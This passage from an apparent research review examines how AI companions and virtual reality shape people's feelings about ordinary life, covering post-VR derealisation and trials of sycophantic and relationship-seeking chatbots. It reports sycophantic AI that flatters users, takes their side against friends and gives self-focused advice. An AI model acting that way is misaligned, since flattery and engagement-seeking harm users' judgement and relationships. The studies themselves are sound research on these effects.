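It may seem odd that people expect too much contrast from chocolate but fail to foresee the cost of watching a better video. The two costs are different, though. People seem to overestimate how much they will compare and underestimate how left out they will feel. (Parducci's players did underestimate contrast, but they were earning points for an imaginary salesman and had no pleasures of their own to absorb them.)

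### Which dinners would suffer

If Morewedge and colleagues' results carry over from food to friendship, contrast should depend heavily on how absorbing the woman's evening with her friend is. While the friend is telling her something gripping, she will have no attention to spare for her AI companion. She is more likely to think of it when the friend looks at her phone or complains about the landlord. Quiet company, such as an old couple reading in the same room, might then suffer more from contrast than lively company, even if people value it just as much.

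How alike the companion and the friend are should also matter. Zellner and colleagues found less contrast between things that people put in different categories. Morewedge and colleagues found none between chips and chocolate when students ate at a normal pace, but students did compare the two when they ate slowly. So thinking of a companion as a clever app rather than a friend might protect a user from the comparison during a good conversation but not during a dull one. No experiment here tested this with people instead of food.

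None of these experiments exposed people to the more appealing alternative every day. No exposure lasted longer than an episode of a television series, and the researchers measured its effect almost immediately. Months of using an AI companion or virtual world could make comparison so habitual that it no longer takes much attention, and people would then enjoy even a lively dinner less.

Unlike chocolate or centrefolds, an AI companion can also affect a user's opinion of her friends by talking about them. When the woman gets home from dinner, she may tell it about the evening. If it agrees that her friend sounded selfish, she may think less of the friend without comparing her to the companion.

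## Low mood and a sense of unreality after leaving virtual reality

Leaving a virtual world might lower someone's mood even if they don't compare it with ordinary life, much as people can wake up groggy from a nap. In 2005, Behr and colleagues listed "dysfunctional re-entry into the real world" among the risks of virtual environments, according to Parsons (2021) in *Ethical Challenges of Using Virtual Environments in the Assessment and Treatment*. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about feelings of unreality after virtual reality (VR), but very little about low mood.

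### Leaving takes longer than removing the headset

Knibbe and colleagues interviewed users in 2018 about the moment of leaving virtual reality. *What's in a BIP?* (Rivière, Malo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some had already left mentally by the time they took off the headset, while others felt that they were out only when they could see and hear the room again. *A Qualitative Post-Experience Method for Evaluating Changes in VR Presence Experience* (2019) also divides the exit into a mental transition, when the user becomes aware that the experience is ending, and a physical one. Disappointment could begin with that awareness, before the user takes off the headset.

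Taking off the headset brings back the light, noise and other people in the room. Some of Knibbe's interviewees described feeling observed, which could lower someone's mood regardless of how good or bad the virtual world was.

The senses then have to readjust. Researchers at Clemson University analysed 1,710 comments from an online forum for owners of the HTC Vive headset in *Lingering effects associated with the consumer use of virtual reality* (2022). One man missed when he reached for a carton of milk after playing a game in which his virtual hands were further from his body than his real ones. Another user let go of a cup of coffee over the carpet, probably because objects in the game stayed in the hand without being gripped. Road to VR's *Users Feeling ‘Stuck in Virtual Reality’ After Removing Their Headset* describes research at the University of Chicago on similar distortions in memory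 and in people's sense of where their bodies are.

Finally, users have to turn their attention back to the room and whatever needs doing there. *Post-gaming return to reality* introduces an eight-item scale on which players report how often they disengage from a game after a session and take up something else. The scale covers attention and motivation, though, so someone could turn promptly to other tasks and still feel miserable.

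These steps can overlap. Rivière and colleagues interviewed 14 people about 57 moments when something disrupted their sense of being in a virtual world. They also cite research in which users kept some sense of being in the virtual world while dealing with an experimenter in the real room. If people can feel partly present in the room while wearing a headset, they may also feel partly present in the virtual world for a while after taking it off, which would match many descriptions of unreality after VR.

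Some ways of leaving VR may be gentler than others. In *Beyond the TV*, Kowada, Uranishi and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of eight ways to return from VR, in which participants mostly preferred those that didn't require them to do anything. Their own system fades the room back in. But people might like an exit and still feel low an hour later, and they didn't measure mood, only presence (the sense of being in the virtual place), engagement and workload.

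### Queasy, detached or sad

Users sometimes call whatever follows a long session a "VR hangover". The phrase covers at least three complaints, and they probably have different causes.

Motion-related discomfort, or cybersickness, includes nausea, dizziness and eye strain. The leading explanation is that the eyes signal movement while the balance organs in the inner ear signal none. *Examination of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality* (2023) compared people's symptoms during VR and immediately afterwards. Most symptoms had eased significantly, but the eye symptoms were about as bad as before. Sore eyes may well make ordinary activities less enjoyable, and researchers who asked only about mood could mistake this for disappointment with the real world.

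Derealisation feels quite different. In 2014, the game developer Lee Vermeulen tried a headset and later began to feel strange while talking to a colleague. He knew the demonstration was over, but "a lower level part of my mind couldn't exactly be sure" (quoted in Searles, 2016, *Virtual Reality Can Leave You With an Existential Hangover*). Only walking around or touching things made the feeling go away. Many users in the Clemson study also touched a desk or a wall to check that it was real. This works because headsets imitate sight well but touch badly, so it may stop working as they get better at imitating touch.

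After painting in mid-air with Google's Tilt Brush, Tobias van Schneider described "a strange feeling of sadness and disappointment" that came over him in everyday life, most often later that day. This "post-VR sadness", as he called it, outlasted his physical symptoms, which usually faded within an hour or two. The sky seemed less colourful to him, and he often ended up staring at a wall.

A person can have all three at once, but derealisation isn't always unpleasant. One novice in the Clemson interviews called the after-effects "kind of exciting", and another felt "kind of sad" when they stopped. So evidence that VR makes the world seem unreal doesn't show that it makes people unhappy.

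### Half an hour of Skyrim

Worried users often cite a small 2010 study by Frederick Aardema and colleagues. Thirty people answered questionnaires before and after a VR session. Afterwards they reported more dissociation, which is detachment from oneself or one's surroundings and includes both depersonalisation and derealisation (Koch, 2022, *VR and Reality Dissociation*). They also felt less present in reality. According to Searles, the effects were mild, along the lines of "I see things around me differently than usual", and were greater in people who already tended to dissociate or become immersed.

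Before-and-after scores can't show that VR caused the change. Any absorbing half-hour activity might have had the same effect, and so might a questionnaire that makes people wonder for the first time whether their surroundings look odd.

Peckmann and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial, which Dolan (2022) reports in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*. Eighty adults with no psychiatric or neurological disorder played the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary computer screen. They filled in a standard depersonalisation questionnaire just before playing, just after, a day later and a week later. Symptoms tended to rise in both groups straight after the game, and they rose more in the headset group. They stayed below clinical levels and were no longer evident a day later.

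This is the best evidence that headsets cause derealisation, because participants were randomly assigned to wear one or not. The result is also fairly reassuring, but with only 80 people, the trial could easily have missed a small difference the next day. Niclas Braun, one of its authors, also pointed out that it tested only one game and included no one with an anxiety disorder or a raised risk of psychosis. If Aardema and colleagues are right that people prone to dissociation react more strongly, a trial of healthy adults will understate the effect on them.

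In the trial, an ordinary video game seems to have caused some derealisation in the screen group. This casts doubt on Aardema's suggestion to Searles that derealisation might come from the same conflict between eyes and inner ear that people blame for cybersickness, which would explain why books, films and ordinary video games don't tend to cause it. *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming* also casts doubt on the inner-ear explanation, at least with modern equipment. Several people in that study who were new to VR felt mildly or moderately dissociated for an hour or two after playing, and the researchers thought the novelty of the experience might be the reason.

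The user's experience of their body in VR may also matter. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, 25 healthy people dissociated after wearing a headset that showed them live video of themselves from a camera placed in front of them. They were looking at the real room, so derealisation can't depend on a virtual world being more attractive than ordinary life. A dull virtual office might cause as much of it as a beautiful virtual island.

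### New users and long sessions

In *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, a preregistered survey of 754 VR users, Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023) found no linear association between symptoms of depersonalization or derealization and hours of use over the previous six months, after accounting for other factors. Heavy users would be expected to have the most symptoms if each session added to a lasting sense of unreality. Symptoms were more common among younger women, newer users, people who had longer sessions, and people who felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own.

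The forum comments in the Clemson study agree on both of the last two points. Users were almost unanimous that the effects appeared only after at least an hour in VR, and that they stopped within several weeks for people who kept playing. (Participants in the Skyrim trial had symptoms after half an hour, but a questionnaire will pick up feelings too slight for anyone to post about.)

Enthusiast forums and surveys of current users may miss people who felt dreadful after VR and sold their headsets. Experienced users would then seem to have adapted only because the others had left. The second part of the Clemson study partly addresses this problem. The researchers lent headsets to 20 novices for four weeks, asked them to play for five to ten hours a week, and interviewed each of them twice. Fourteen described lingering effects, which had generally become rarer or disappeared by the second interview.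 Since the same people were still playing, dropout can't easily explain the change. However, they may still have had the effects and stopped noticing them.

Those interviews also show that forum posts are a poor guide to how common these experiences are. The 1,710 comments were fewer than one in a thousand of those posted on the forum over two years, yet most of the novices had something to report when an interviewer asked.

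Searles found online accounts from a few people who said their detachment lasted much longer, for days or weeks. *Body-technology interfaces* proposes a "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people who have spent a long time in a virtual body feel estranged from their own and find the physical world "less vivid" or "less engaging". This is not an established diagnosis. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann conclude that typical VR use does not cause long-term symptoms in most users, which does not rule out rare cases.

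### Sadness after films and games

Van Schneider's sadness is much closer than derealisation to the central worry that ordinary life will feel worse by comparison. The evidence for it is much weaker, though, and comes mostly from people's own accounts.

Some of those accounts are not about VR. After the film *Avatar* came out in 2009, some viewers wrote on fan forums that they felt depressed because they could not live on Pandora, its lush fictional moon, and because Earth seemed grey next to it. They had been sitting still in a cinema, so the inner ear explains little of their low mood, which sounds like the result of comparing Earth with Pandora. But tens of millions of people saw the film, so some of them must have been unhappy already, and their unhappiness may have taken the form of a longing for Pandora for a while.

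Video-game players call a similar experience post-game depression. Janowicz and Klimczyk (2026), in *Post-game depression scale*, describe it as a sense of emptiness after finishing a deeply immersive game, and developed the first questionnaire to measure it, in two studies with 373 players. Researchers can use such a questionnaire to identify who feels emptiest after a game, but they can't show that the game caused the emptiness unless they also know how players felt before they started.

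Earlier interviews suggest that players partly miss the characters. Klimczyk, in *What is the post-game depression?*, connects the feeling to players' relationships with the characters, including the one they control. He also found that a fulfilling ending, or a sense of having grown through the game, might protect against it. The contrast between the game and ordinary life can't easily explain this on its own, since a superb ending should make whatever comes next look worse. The finding makes more sense if the player is grieving, because people often cope better with a loss after a proper goodbye.

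Finishing a game also differs from taking off a headset for the night. Van Schneider could have gone back to his painting the next morning, while a player who has finished a story can replay it but already knows what happens.

### A low that needs no comparison

Opponent-process theory explains low mood after pleasure without assuming that people compare one experience with another. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit, who proposed it in 1974, thought that the brain responds to any strong feeling by producing an opposite one. The first feeling starts and stops with its cause, while the opposite one builds slowly and lingers after the cause has gone. With frequent repetition, the opposite feeling becomes stronger and lasts longer, but the first stays the same. At any moment, the person feels the difference between the two.

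One of their examples was parachuting. Novices are terrified during the jump and stunned for a few minutes afterwards, but experienced jumpers are merely tense beforehand and can feel elated for hours afterwards. With something pleasant, repetition has the opposite effect, so the pleasure weakens and the unpleasant feeling afterwards grows. The numbers below are invented.

| | Pleasure from the virtual world | Opposing feeling | Net feeling |
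|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first session | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Just after the first session | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| End of the twentieth session | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Just after the twentieth session | 0 | 4 | −4 |

After the first session, the user feels a little flat for a few minutes. By the twentieth, the virtual world gives much less net pleasure, and the low that follows is four times as deep and may last all evening. Going back in relieves the low for a while, which is why Solomon and Corbit also applied the theory to addiction.

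Contrast and opponent processes both predict low mood after the headset comes off, so van Schneider's account fits either. But an opposing feeling should dull everything for a while and then fade, whereas a reminder of VR could bring contrast back the following week. His complaint that the sky had lost its colour suggests contrast, because he had just been painting on a better sky in VR. Sitting and staring at a wall sounds more like the general dullness an opposing feeling would cause.

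The effect of repeated use should also help distinguish the two explanations. If opponent processes cause the low, it should get worse over many sessions close together and weaken after a long break. The known after-effects of VR mostly fade as people keep playing, and the vivid dreams that some Clemson forum users reported returned when they resumed VR after several weeks away. If sadness follows the same pattern, the opponent-process theory is probably wrong about headsets. But these findings concern dreams and odd perceptions, and no one seems to have tracked users' sadness from session to session.

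A more ordinary possibility is that derealisation itself makes people sad. Van Schneider described his state as detachment more than depression. Aardema told Searles that his initial study gave "some indication" that depressive feelings were important in relation to dissociation, and that the connection needed more research. If derealisation does cause the sadness, van Schneider's should have become rarer as he got used to VR, however beautiful his paintings were.

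### When mood held up

Post-immersion dysphoria means feeling worse after a session than before it, not just losing the pleasure of the session. Someone whose mood is 5 before a session, 8 during it and 4 afterwards would fit that description. If their mood returns to 5 instead, taking off the headset will still feel like a drop, but the session has done no harm.

In *Novel Virtual Reality Intervention for Stress Reduction*, a pilot study of patients with or at risk of heart disease, some patients stayed relaxed after they took off the headset, while others were "not able to extend the bliss". One man's daily stresses came flooding back, especially once a researcher handed him a survey. His mood probably just returned to where it was before the session, since he had those stresses when he arrived, but this could easily be mistaken for a drop below that level.

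*Virtual tourism for older adults living in residential care* (Fiocco, Millett and colleagues, 2021) measured mood before and after virtual reality sessions. Eighteen residents with an average age of 84 watched immersive travel films for six to ten minutes, three times a week for six weeks. Averaged over all sessions, anxiety scores fell from 31 to 24. Happiness scores rose from 69 to 74, which was not statistically significant. Based on the reported figures, the true change in happiness could plausibly be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about 11, so a large drop is very unlikely. The residents looked forward to the sessions, which may have raised their happiness scores beforehand and made any drop easier to see.

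The contrast explanation doesn't fit these residents well. Nearly all had once travelled often and almost none still could, so seeing Paris in a headset might have made the lounge feel worse by comparison. Two said they were sad they could no longer visit such places, though they still valued the virtual trips. Quality of life and social engagement rose over the six weeks, and several residents said the trips gave them something to talk about. Because the study had no control group, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from VR and how much from regular visits by friendly research assistants.

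The study can't rule out van Schneider's kind of sadness, because the sessions were far shorter than the hour after which forum users began to notice effects. The researchers also measured mood straight after each film, so they could have missed a sadness that, like his, outlasted the physical symptoms. One resident said the energy he got from the films lasted for the rest of the day, but the researchers didn't ask the whole group how they felt later on.

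### Long sessions and worlds that AI generates

Studies of long sessions are rare. The Clemson paper cites a 2014 case study in which one person spent 24 hours in VR and was confused several times about whether he was in the virtual world or the real one. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked people's mood in the hours after a long session, although headsets are now good enough for people to spend whole evenings in them.

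There seems to be no such evidence on AI-generated worlds either, which an AI system creates from a description and keeps generating as the user moves around. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, was an early example. For now, any prediction about how people will feel after leaving these worlds has to rely on research on older games and headsets.

That research supports different predictions. A generated world doesn't have to end, so users might avoid the emptiness that follows a finished story. But they would also never get the fulfilling ending that seems to soften that emptiness, and every exit would be an interruption. A world built around one person's wishes has more potential than a travel film to make ordinary life seem worse by comparison. And if novelty causes derealisation, experienced users may not adapt to a world that is different every night.

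## How an AI companion changes what people expect of each other

In *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued that people judge a relationship by two standards. The comparison level is what a person thinks a relationship ought to give them, based mostly on relationships they have had or seen, and it determines how satisfied they are. The comparison level for alternatives is what they could get from the best alternative open to them, and it determines whether they stay.

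Both standards apply to what Thibaut and Kelley called outcomes, the rewards of a relationship minus its costs. When the woman in the dinner example tells her friend about a bad week, she has to explain who everyone is, listen to the story about the landlord in return, and risk hearing that she was in the wrong. Suppose the friend's understanding is worth 9 points to her and these costs come to 4, while the companion's understanding is worth 7 and its costs come to 1. The companion then gives her the better outcome, 6 to 5, even though her friend understands her better.

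The table shows what could then happen to their dinners, again with invented numbers. Before she had the companion, her alternative to dinner was an evening of television, worth 3.

| | Dinner | Comparison level | Comparison level for alternatives | Satisfaction with dinner | Advantage over staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the companion | 5 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +2 |
| Only the comparison level rises | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | −0.5 | +2 |
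| Only the alternative improves | 5 | 4 | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Both rise | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −1 |

If an AI companion raises only a person's comparison level, her standard for judging time with other people, dinner with them disappoints her, but she still goes because watching television at home would be worse. If the companion only makes staying home more appealing, she would enjoy dinner as much as ever but stays home with it instead. Researchers would need to ask how satisfied she is with dinner to detect the first change, and track how often she goes out to detect the second.

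### What an agreeable AI provides

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether AI can shift expectations in this way. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026, and the fourth was the three-week trial described earlier. GPT-4o was used for both the sycophantic AI and the neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Language models tend to agree with people even without instructions to do so, so the researchers had the model revise each neutral reply to remove any remaining affirmation.

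In an initial study, 228 people rated how much various kinds of support would matter in a conversation about a personal problem. Some imagined talking to someone close to them, and others to an AI chatbot. People wanted much more emotional support, meaning understanding and care, from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted much more esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths, from a person (d = 0.64). They wanted practical advice about equally from both.

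Another 391 people discussed a problem of their own with either the sycophantic AI or the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), but not for information. So people may go to a chatbot mainly for advice and, if it agrees with them, get the kind of support they would normally want from a friend.

In the third study, 592 people each named a friend, relative or romantic partner they would usually turn to. Each then talked to one of the AIs about their problem and predicted how the same conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were larger when the person was a friend or relative rather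 than a romantic partner.

These effects are small, and they are predictions. Morewedge and colleagues' students predicted far more contrast from chocolate and sardines than they experienced. Talking to a friend may likewise turn out to take no extra effort once the friend is listening. But a woman who expects the conversation to be hard work, and feels she has already talked enough, may never call her friend to find out.

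### Twelve conversations in three weeks

In the trial, people in the three AI groups each had 12 conversations about careers, relationships, habits and similar topics. The AI kept no memory between conversations, but users of the sycophantic AI still felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group.

People who used the sycophantic AI ended up almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19). In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, their alternatives had improved. They were also 0.19 points less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, as we would expect if their comparison level (the standard they judge relationships by) had risen too.

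The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in how well understood they felt by other people (d = −0.08). They also spent about as much time with friends and family, but the sycophantic group was less satisfied. Together, these results are some of the trial's best evidence for comparison.

On average, both groups still felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Like the companion in the worked example, the sycophantic AI made people feel slightly less understood than friends do, but took much less effort.

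Ibrahim and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate change. They estimated that the narrower gap between AI and people accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, or about 0.08 of the 0.19 points. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference on its own. They conclude that satisfaction fell because the gap between the AI and the people in participants' lives had become so small. This fits Zellner and colleagues' experiments with drinks and birds, in which contrast was stronger between things that people put in the same category.

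Many people would choose the sycophantic AI. In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Letting users pick a style is therefore unlikely to protect them, and training on users' approval also pushes AI systems towards sycophancy.

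### Other explanations for the lower satisfaction

The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap is how understood people feel by others minus how understood they feel by the AI. Even if the AI had no effect on how people see their friends, people whose friends understand them well would tend to have both a wider gap and higher satisfaction. The sycophantic AI would narrow the gap simply by making people feel more understood. In a mediation analysis, the narrower gap would then appear to lower satisfaction, even if feeling understood by the AI had no effect on satisfaction. This would also explain why feeling understood by the AI didn't account for the difference by itself.

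Mediation also has a more familiar weakness. The researchers randomised which AI people used but not the size of the gap, so something else could have changed both the gap and satisfaction. Neither problem affects the difference in satisfaction between the groups, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

Of the trial's four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice clearly changed. Feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and a tendency to rate oneself above others did not. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had preregistered it. The difference in satisfaction remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), but with about 340 people in each group, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.35. Someone should repeat the trial with satisfaction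 as a primary outcome.

The choice of comparison group matters even more. Twelve conversations with an AI that never takes your side could make your friends seem unusually warm, so the neutral group's satisfaction may have risen while the sycophantic group's stayed the same. Comparing the sycophantic group with the group without AI would help check this, but the paper's main text compares satisfaction only with the neutral group. The trial therefore shows that an affirming AI leaves people less satisfied than an impartial one does, but not that it is worse for them than no AI.

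Evidence on AI use in general is mixed. In the same trial, people who used any of the AIs had slightly better overall well-being than those who used none, though Ibrahim and colleagues call this result only suggestive. But in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. These users became less lonely than people who gave up the assistants for a day. Most of them had used AI mainly for practical tasks, so comparing people with an AI companion is unlikely to explain the difference.

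The sycophantic group's social lives may also have actually become worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and that users felt more inclined to act on it. Someone who follows such advice may be worse company at dinner, in which case their friend would enjoy the evening less too.

Alternatively, the AI may have persuaded people to think less of their friends. A study led by Myra Cheng found that agreeable AI left users more convinced that they were right and less empathetic (Stanford University, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues looked for similar effects in another 1,099 people who discussed a conflict with an AI. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or find it harder to see that person's point of view. These findings don't quite contradict each other, because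 people can become surer of their own side without blaming anyone else more. We also can't infer much from one conversation about the effects of twelve, especially if several concern the same friend.

### AI partners as a standard for human ones

Unlike people in the trials, who used whichever AI the researchers gave them, interviewees have usually chosen their companion and kept it for months. Some openly compare people with it. Maleki (2025) interviewed 10 young users of Character.AI for *Beyond Dependency*. One said they always compared the AI's character with people's flaws and expected people to be like the AI. Another wanted people "to treat me like AI does" and avoided seeing them often.

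Maleki describes a loop in which users come to depend on the chatbot, idealise it, and only then start to compare real relationships with it. Those relationships disappoint them, so they return to the chatbot. The loop is plausible, but users may start comparing without first becoming dependent. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, satisfaction was lower after three weeks with an AI that kept no memory between conversations, and few people are likely to have become deeply attached to it.

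In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, AI companions raised people's standards in very different ways. A man of 22 said that his mother didn't really know how to comfort him, and that his AI companion had made him realise he wanted a partner who could. A woman of 21 learned what to avoid. Her companion, created by another user, was based on a possessive character from a book she hadn't read, and she disliked it enough to watch out for possessive men in future. Plenty of people can meet both of these standards. It is less clear that many could meet the standard of another interviewee, who wanted someone to understand her without her having to spell everything out and said that her AI never got tired of trying.

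Some interviewees changed how they behaved with other people. One used to keep quiet until she exploded, but learned to tell a boyfriend straight away when he had upset her. Another called her companion "a trial run". It gave her pep talks before she started college, where she made friends she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. If companions often do this, some people will have better times with their friends.

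An AI companion can improve some of a person's social skills and weaken others. A 21-year-old woman whose family lashed out in anger when she was growing up said her companion had taught her to pause and name her feelings, and that she was now calmer when others lost their tempers. She also found it harder to comfort people because she had got used to receiving validation without giving it. Her friends might appreciate her patience but miss being comforted. A survey that asked only how satisfied she was with her friends would not measure either change.

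Comparison can also favour people. The woman who called her companion a trial run eventually ended the relationship because she wanted to watch films with someone, and it could only discuss them by looking up things to say. The student who compared life without her companion to taking drugs felt a sense of loss whenever she saw beautiful scenery while travelling, because he couldn't see it with her. Having a companion seems to have shown both women what they could get only from a human partner.

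Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and proposed an "AI amplifier effect" that may explain why accounts differ so much. They suggest that a companion adapts to its user and therefore intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings. One interviewee used her conversations to work through past experiences and said she had learned to manage her expectations in relationships. Interviewees who already took a gloomy view of human relationships were more likely to expect their AI relationship to last. But the explanation is hard to test after the fact, because nearly any outcome can be traced to something the user felt before. Researchers would have to record users' attitudes before they start and use them to predict who will end up better or worse off.

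One woman told Pang and colleagues that she no longer needed to rely on "any men or friends", and was proud of it. Thibaut and Kelley would say that her alternatives had improved. That could hurt good friends who now see less of her. But by Thibaut and Kelley's theory, people also stay with partners who treat them badly when being alone seems worse. An AI companion that makes being alone bearable could enable someone in that position to leave.

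### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or playing word games without AI, such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

The two groups never differed significantly in loneliness, in social health (a broad measure that includes how people feel about the things they do with others), or in how far they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. They differed only in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a 5-point scale, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game group 1.46. The difference was similar after two weeks but no longer significant after three. Perhaps chatting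 with Replika made people want more company for a while, or perhaps a daily crossword distracted the word-game group from wanting it.

Guingrich and Graziano found a clearer pattern among the Replika users. Those who had most wanted company at the start were more likely to attribute humanlike qualities, such as consciousness, to the chatbot, which is called anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start did not predict this. Users who anthropomorphised Replika more also thought it had affected their relationships more (0.52). They mostly thought the effect was good, and by the last day the correlation between anthropomorphism and seeing the effect as positive had reached 0.71.

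The users who saw Replika as most humanlike reported the most benefit, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a companion will make friends seem worse when its user thinks of it as a person. They might have carried some warmth over from the chatbot to their friends, which would be assimilation. But they may have been wrong about its effects, because anthropomorphism had no significant relation to their scores for social health. It is also hard for people to notice that their own standards have risen, so the woman at dinner would probably think the dinner was at fault.

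Some of the pattern may have little to do with chatbots. People in the control group anthropomorphised the word games too, perhaps thinking of them as opponents. Those who did so more also reported that the games had affected their relationships more, and in the mediation analysis this link was about as strong as for Replika (0.31 compared with 0.30). Some people may give higher ratings to everything. But people who wanted company anthropomorphised Replika more, and that link seemed specific to Replika.

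### How the results could all be true

The null result from Replika makes a large effect from three weeks of light use unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect as small as the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial (d = 0.20). If Replika lowered social health by that much, a study with 155 people would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

The conversations were also very different. Ibrahim and colleagues gave people personal topics to discuss with an AI that backed them up every time. Guingrich and Graziano suggested no topics and sensibly asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive, but it is hard to feel deeply understood while withholding such things. If effortless understanding is what raises people's expectations of each other, the Replika conversations offered less opportunity for it.

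*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a larger, four-week experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot by text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, for personal or other conversations. Here too, neither the voice nor the type of conversation significantly changed loneliness or time with other people. The experiment may have missed an effect because the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with its users, and their main outcomes did not include satisfaction with other people. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they had, which could be because heavy use harmed them or because unhappy people used it more.

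Small average effects are also compatible with the strong reactions in the interviews. Average satisfaction would be 0.19 points lower if everyone lost 0.19 points, or if about one person in five lost a whole point and nobody else changed. If that fifth exists, researchers who recruit people in love with an AI will meet many of them. Nobody knows yet how to identify them in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues found no greater effects on their primary outcomes in people with weak social networks or more trust in AI, but satisfaction was not one of those outcomes.

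Large gains for some users and large losses for others could likewise cancel out. Guingrich and Graziano partly checked for this by asking people how much the task had affected their relationships, for better or worse. Replika users reported no more change than people who played word games. But people may not notice such changes, or three weeks may be too short for them to occur. Most of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had been with their companions for at least three months.

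The two standards should also fall at different speeds if a user loses her companion. On the day the app shuts down, her alternative to dinner with friends becomes television again. Her comparison level depends on memory and would probably take longer to fall. Until it did, her friends would keep disappointing her, and she would no longer have the companion either.

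## Attachment to a companion and distress when it is changed or removed

Missing an AI companion can make ordinary life feel worse even when the person isn't comparing the two. Researchers have studied this distress mainly by giving people a warmer or colder AI for a month, and by analysing what users wrote online when companies changed or shut down companions they already had.

### How a bond forms with something that replies

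*How AI Companionship Develops* explains bonds with AI companions through social penetration theory, an older account of friendship in which people grow closer by telling each other more and more personal things. Users tell chatbots a great deal, including things they wouldn't tell another person, partly because they don't expect a chatbot to get annoyed or judge them. The chatbot's warm replies then encourage them to tell it more.

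Some of the bond may come from the user's own habits. In the same study, 110 people who already had AI companions talked once a week to a generic chatbot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, compares users' bonds with AI companions to those between children and their parents. Psychologists recognise an attachment by four signs: a person tries to stay close to someone, feels distress when separated, turns to them for comfort, and feels secure enough because of them to try new things. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence for the last is the weakest. Like a pet, an AI companion is always there and never judges its user. It can also discuss a bad day at work, as a friend can,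 but without being busy or critical.

A companion can also seem to need its user. De Freitas argues that this makes leaving harder, because the user both gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone who is suffering. If he is right, a user might neglect her friends because she feels responsible for the companion, even if she enjoys her friends' company more.

### Wanting more and liking less

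People usually like what they want, but they can keep wanting something after they stop liking it, as when someone is still checking their phone an hour after it stopped being fun. In severe cases, such as drug addiction, people keep wanting something that harms them.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in their trial of AI models. They used a steering vector to vary the models' relationship-seeking behaviour, which included joking, expressing simulated emotion, claiming to have had human experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers while generating a reply, and a steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to these partway through. Adding this one made the replies warmer and more personal, and adding half of it had a weaker effect. Subtracting it made the replies more formal.

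The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector's numbers until adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. Simply telling the model to be friendly would have been less reliable, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. When a simulated user asked the models to act more like a tool, those that had only been told to be friendly lost almost all of their friendliness, while the steered model barely changed.

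The 2,026 British adults in the trial each got one of five versions of the model, from very formal to very warm, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference (warmer minus colder) | Change over the four weeks |
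|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +5.4 | The warmer AI's advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with a warmer AI |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with a warmer AI |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

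The gap in ratings fell from 11 points to 4 because people came to like the warmer versions of the AI less and the colder versions more. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19.

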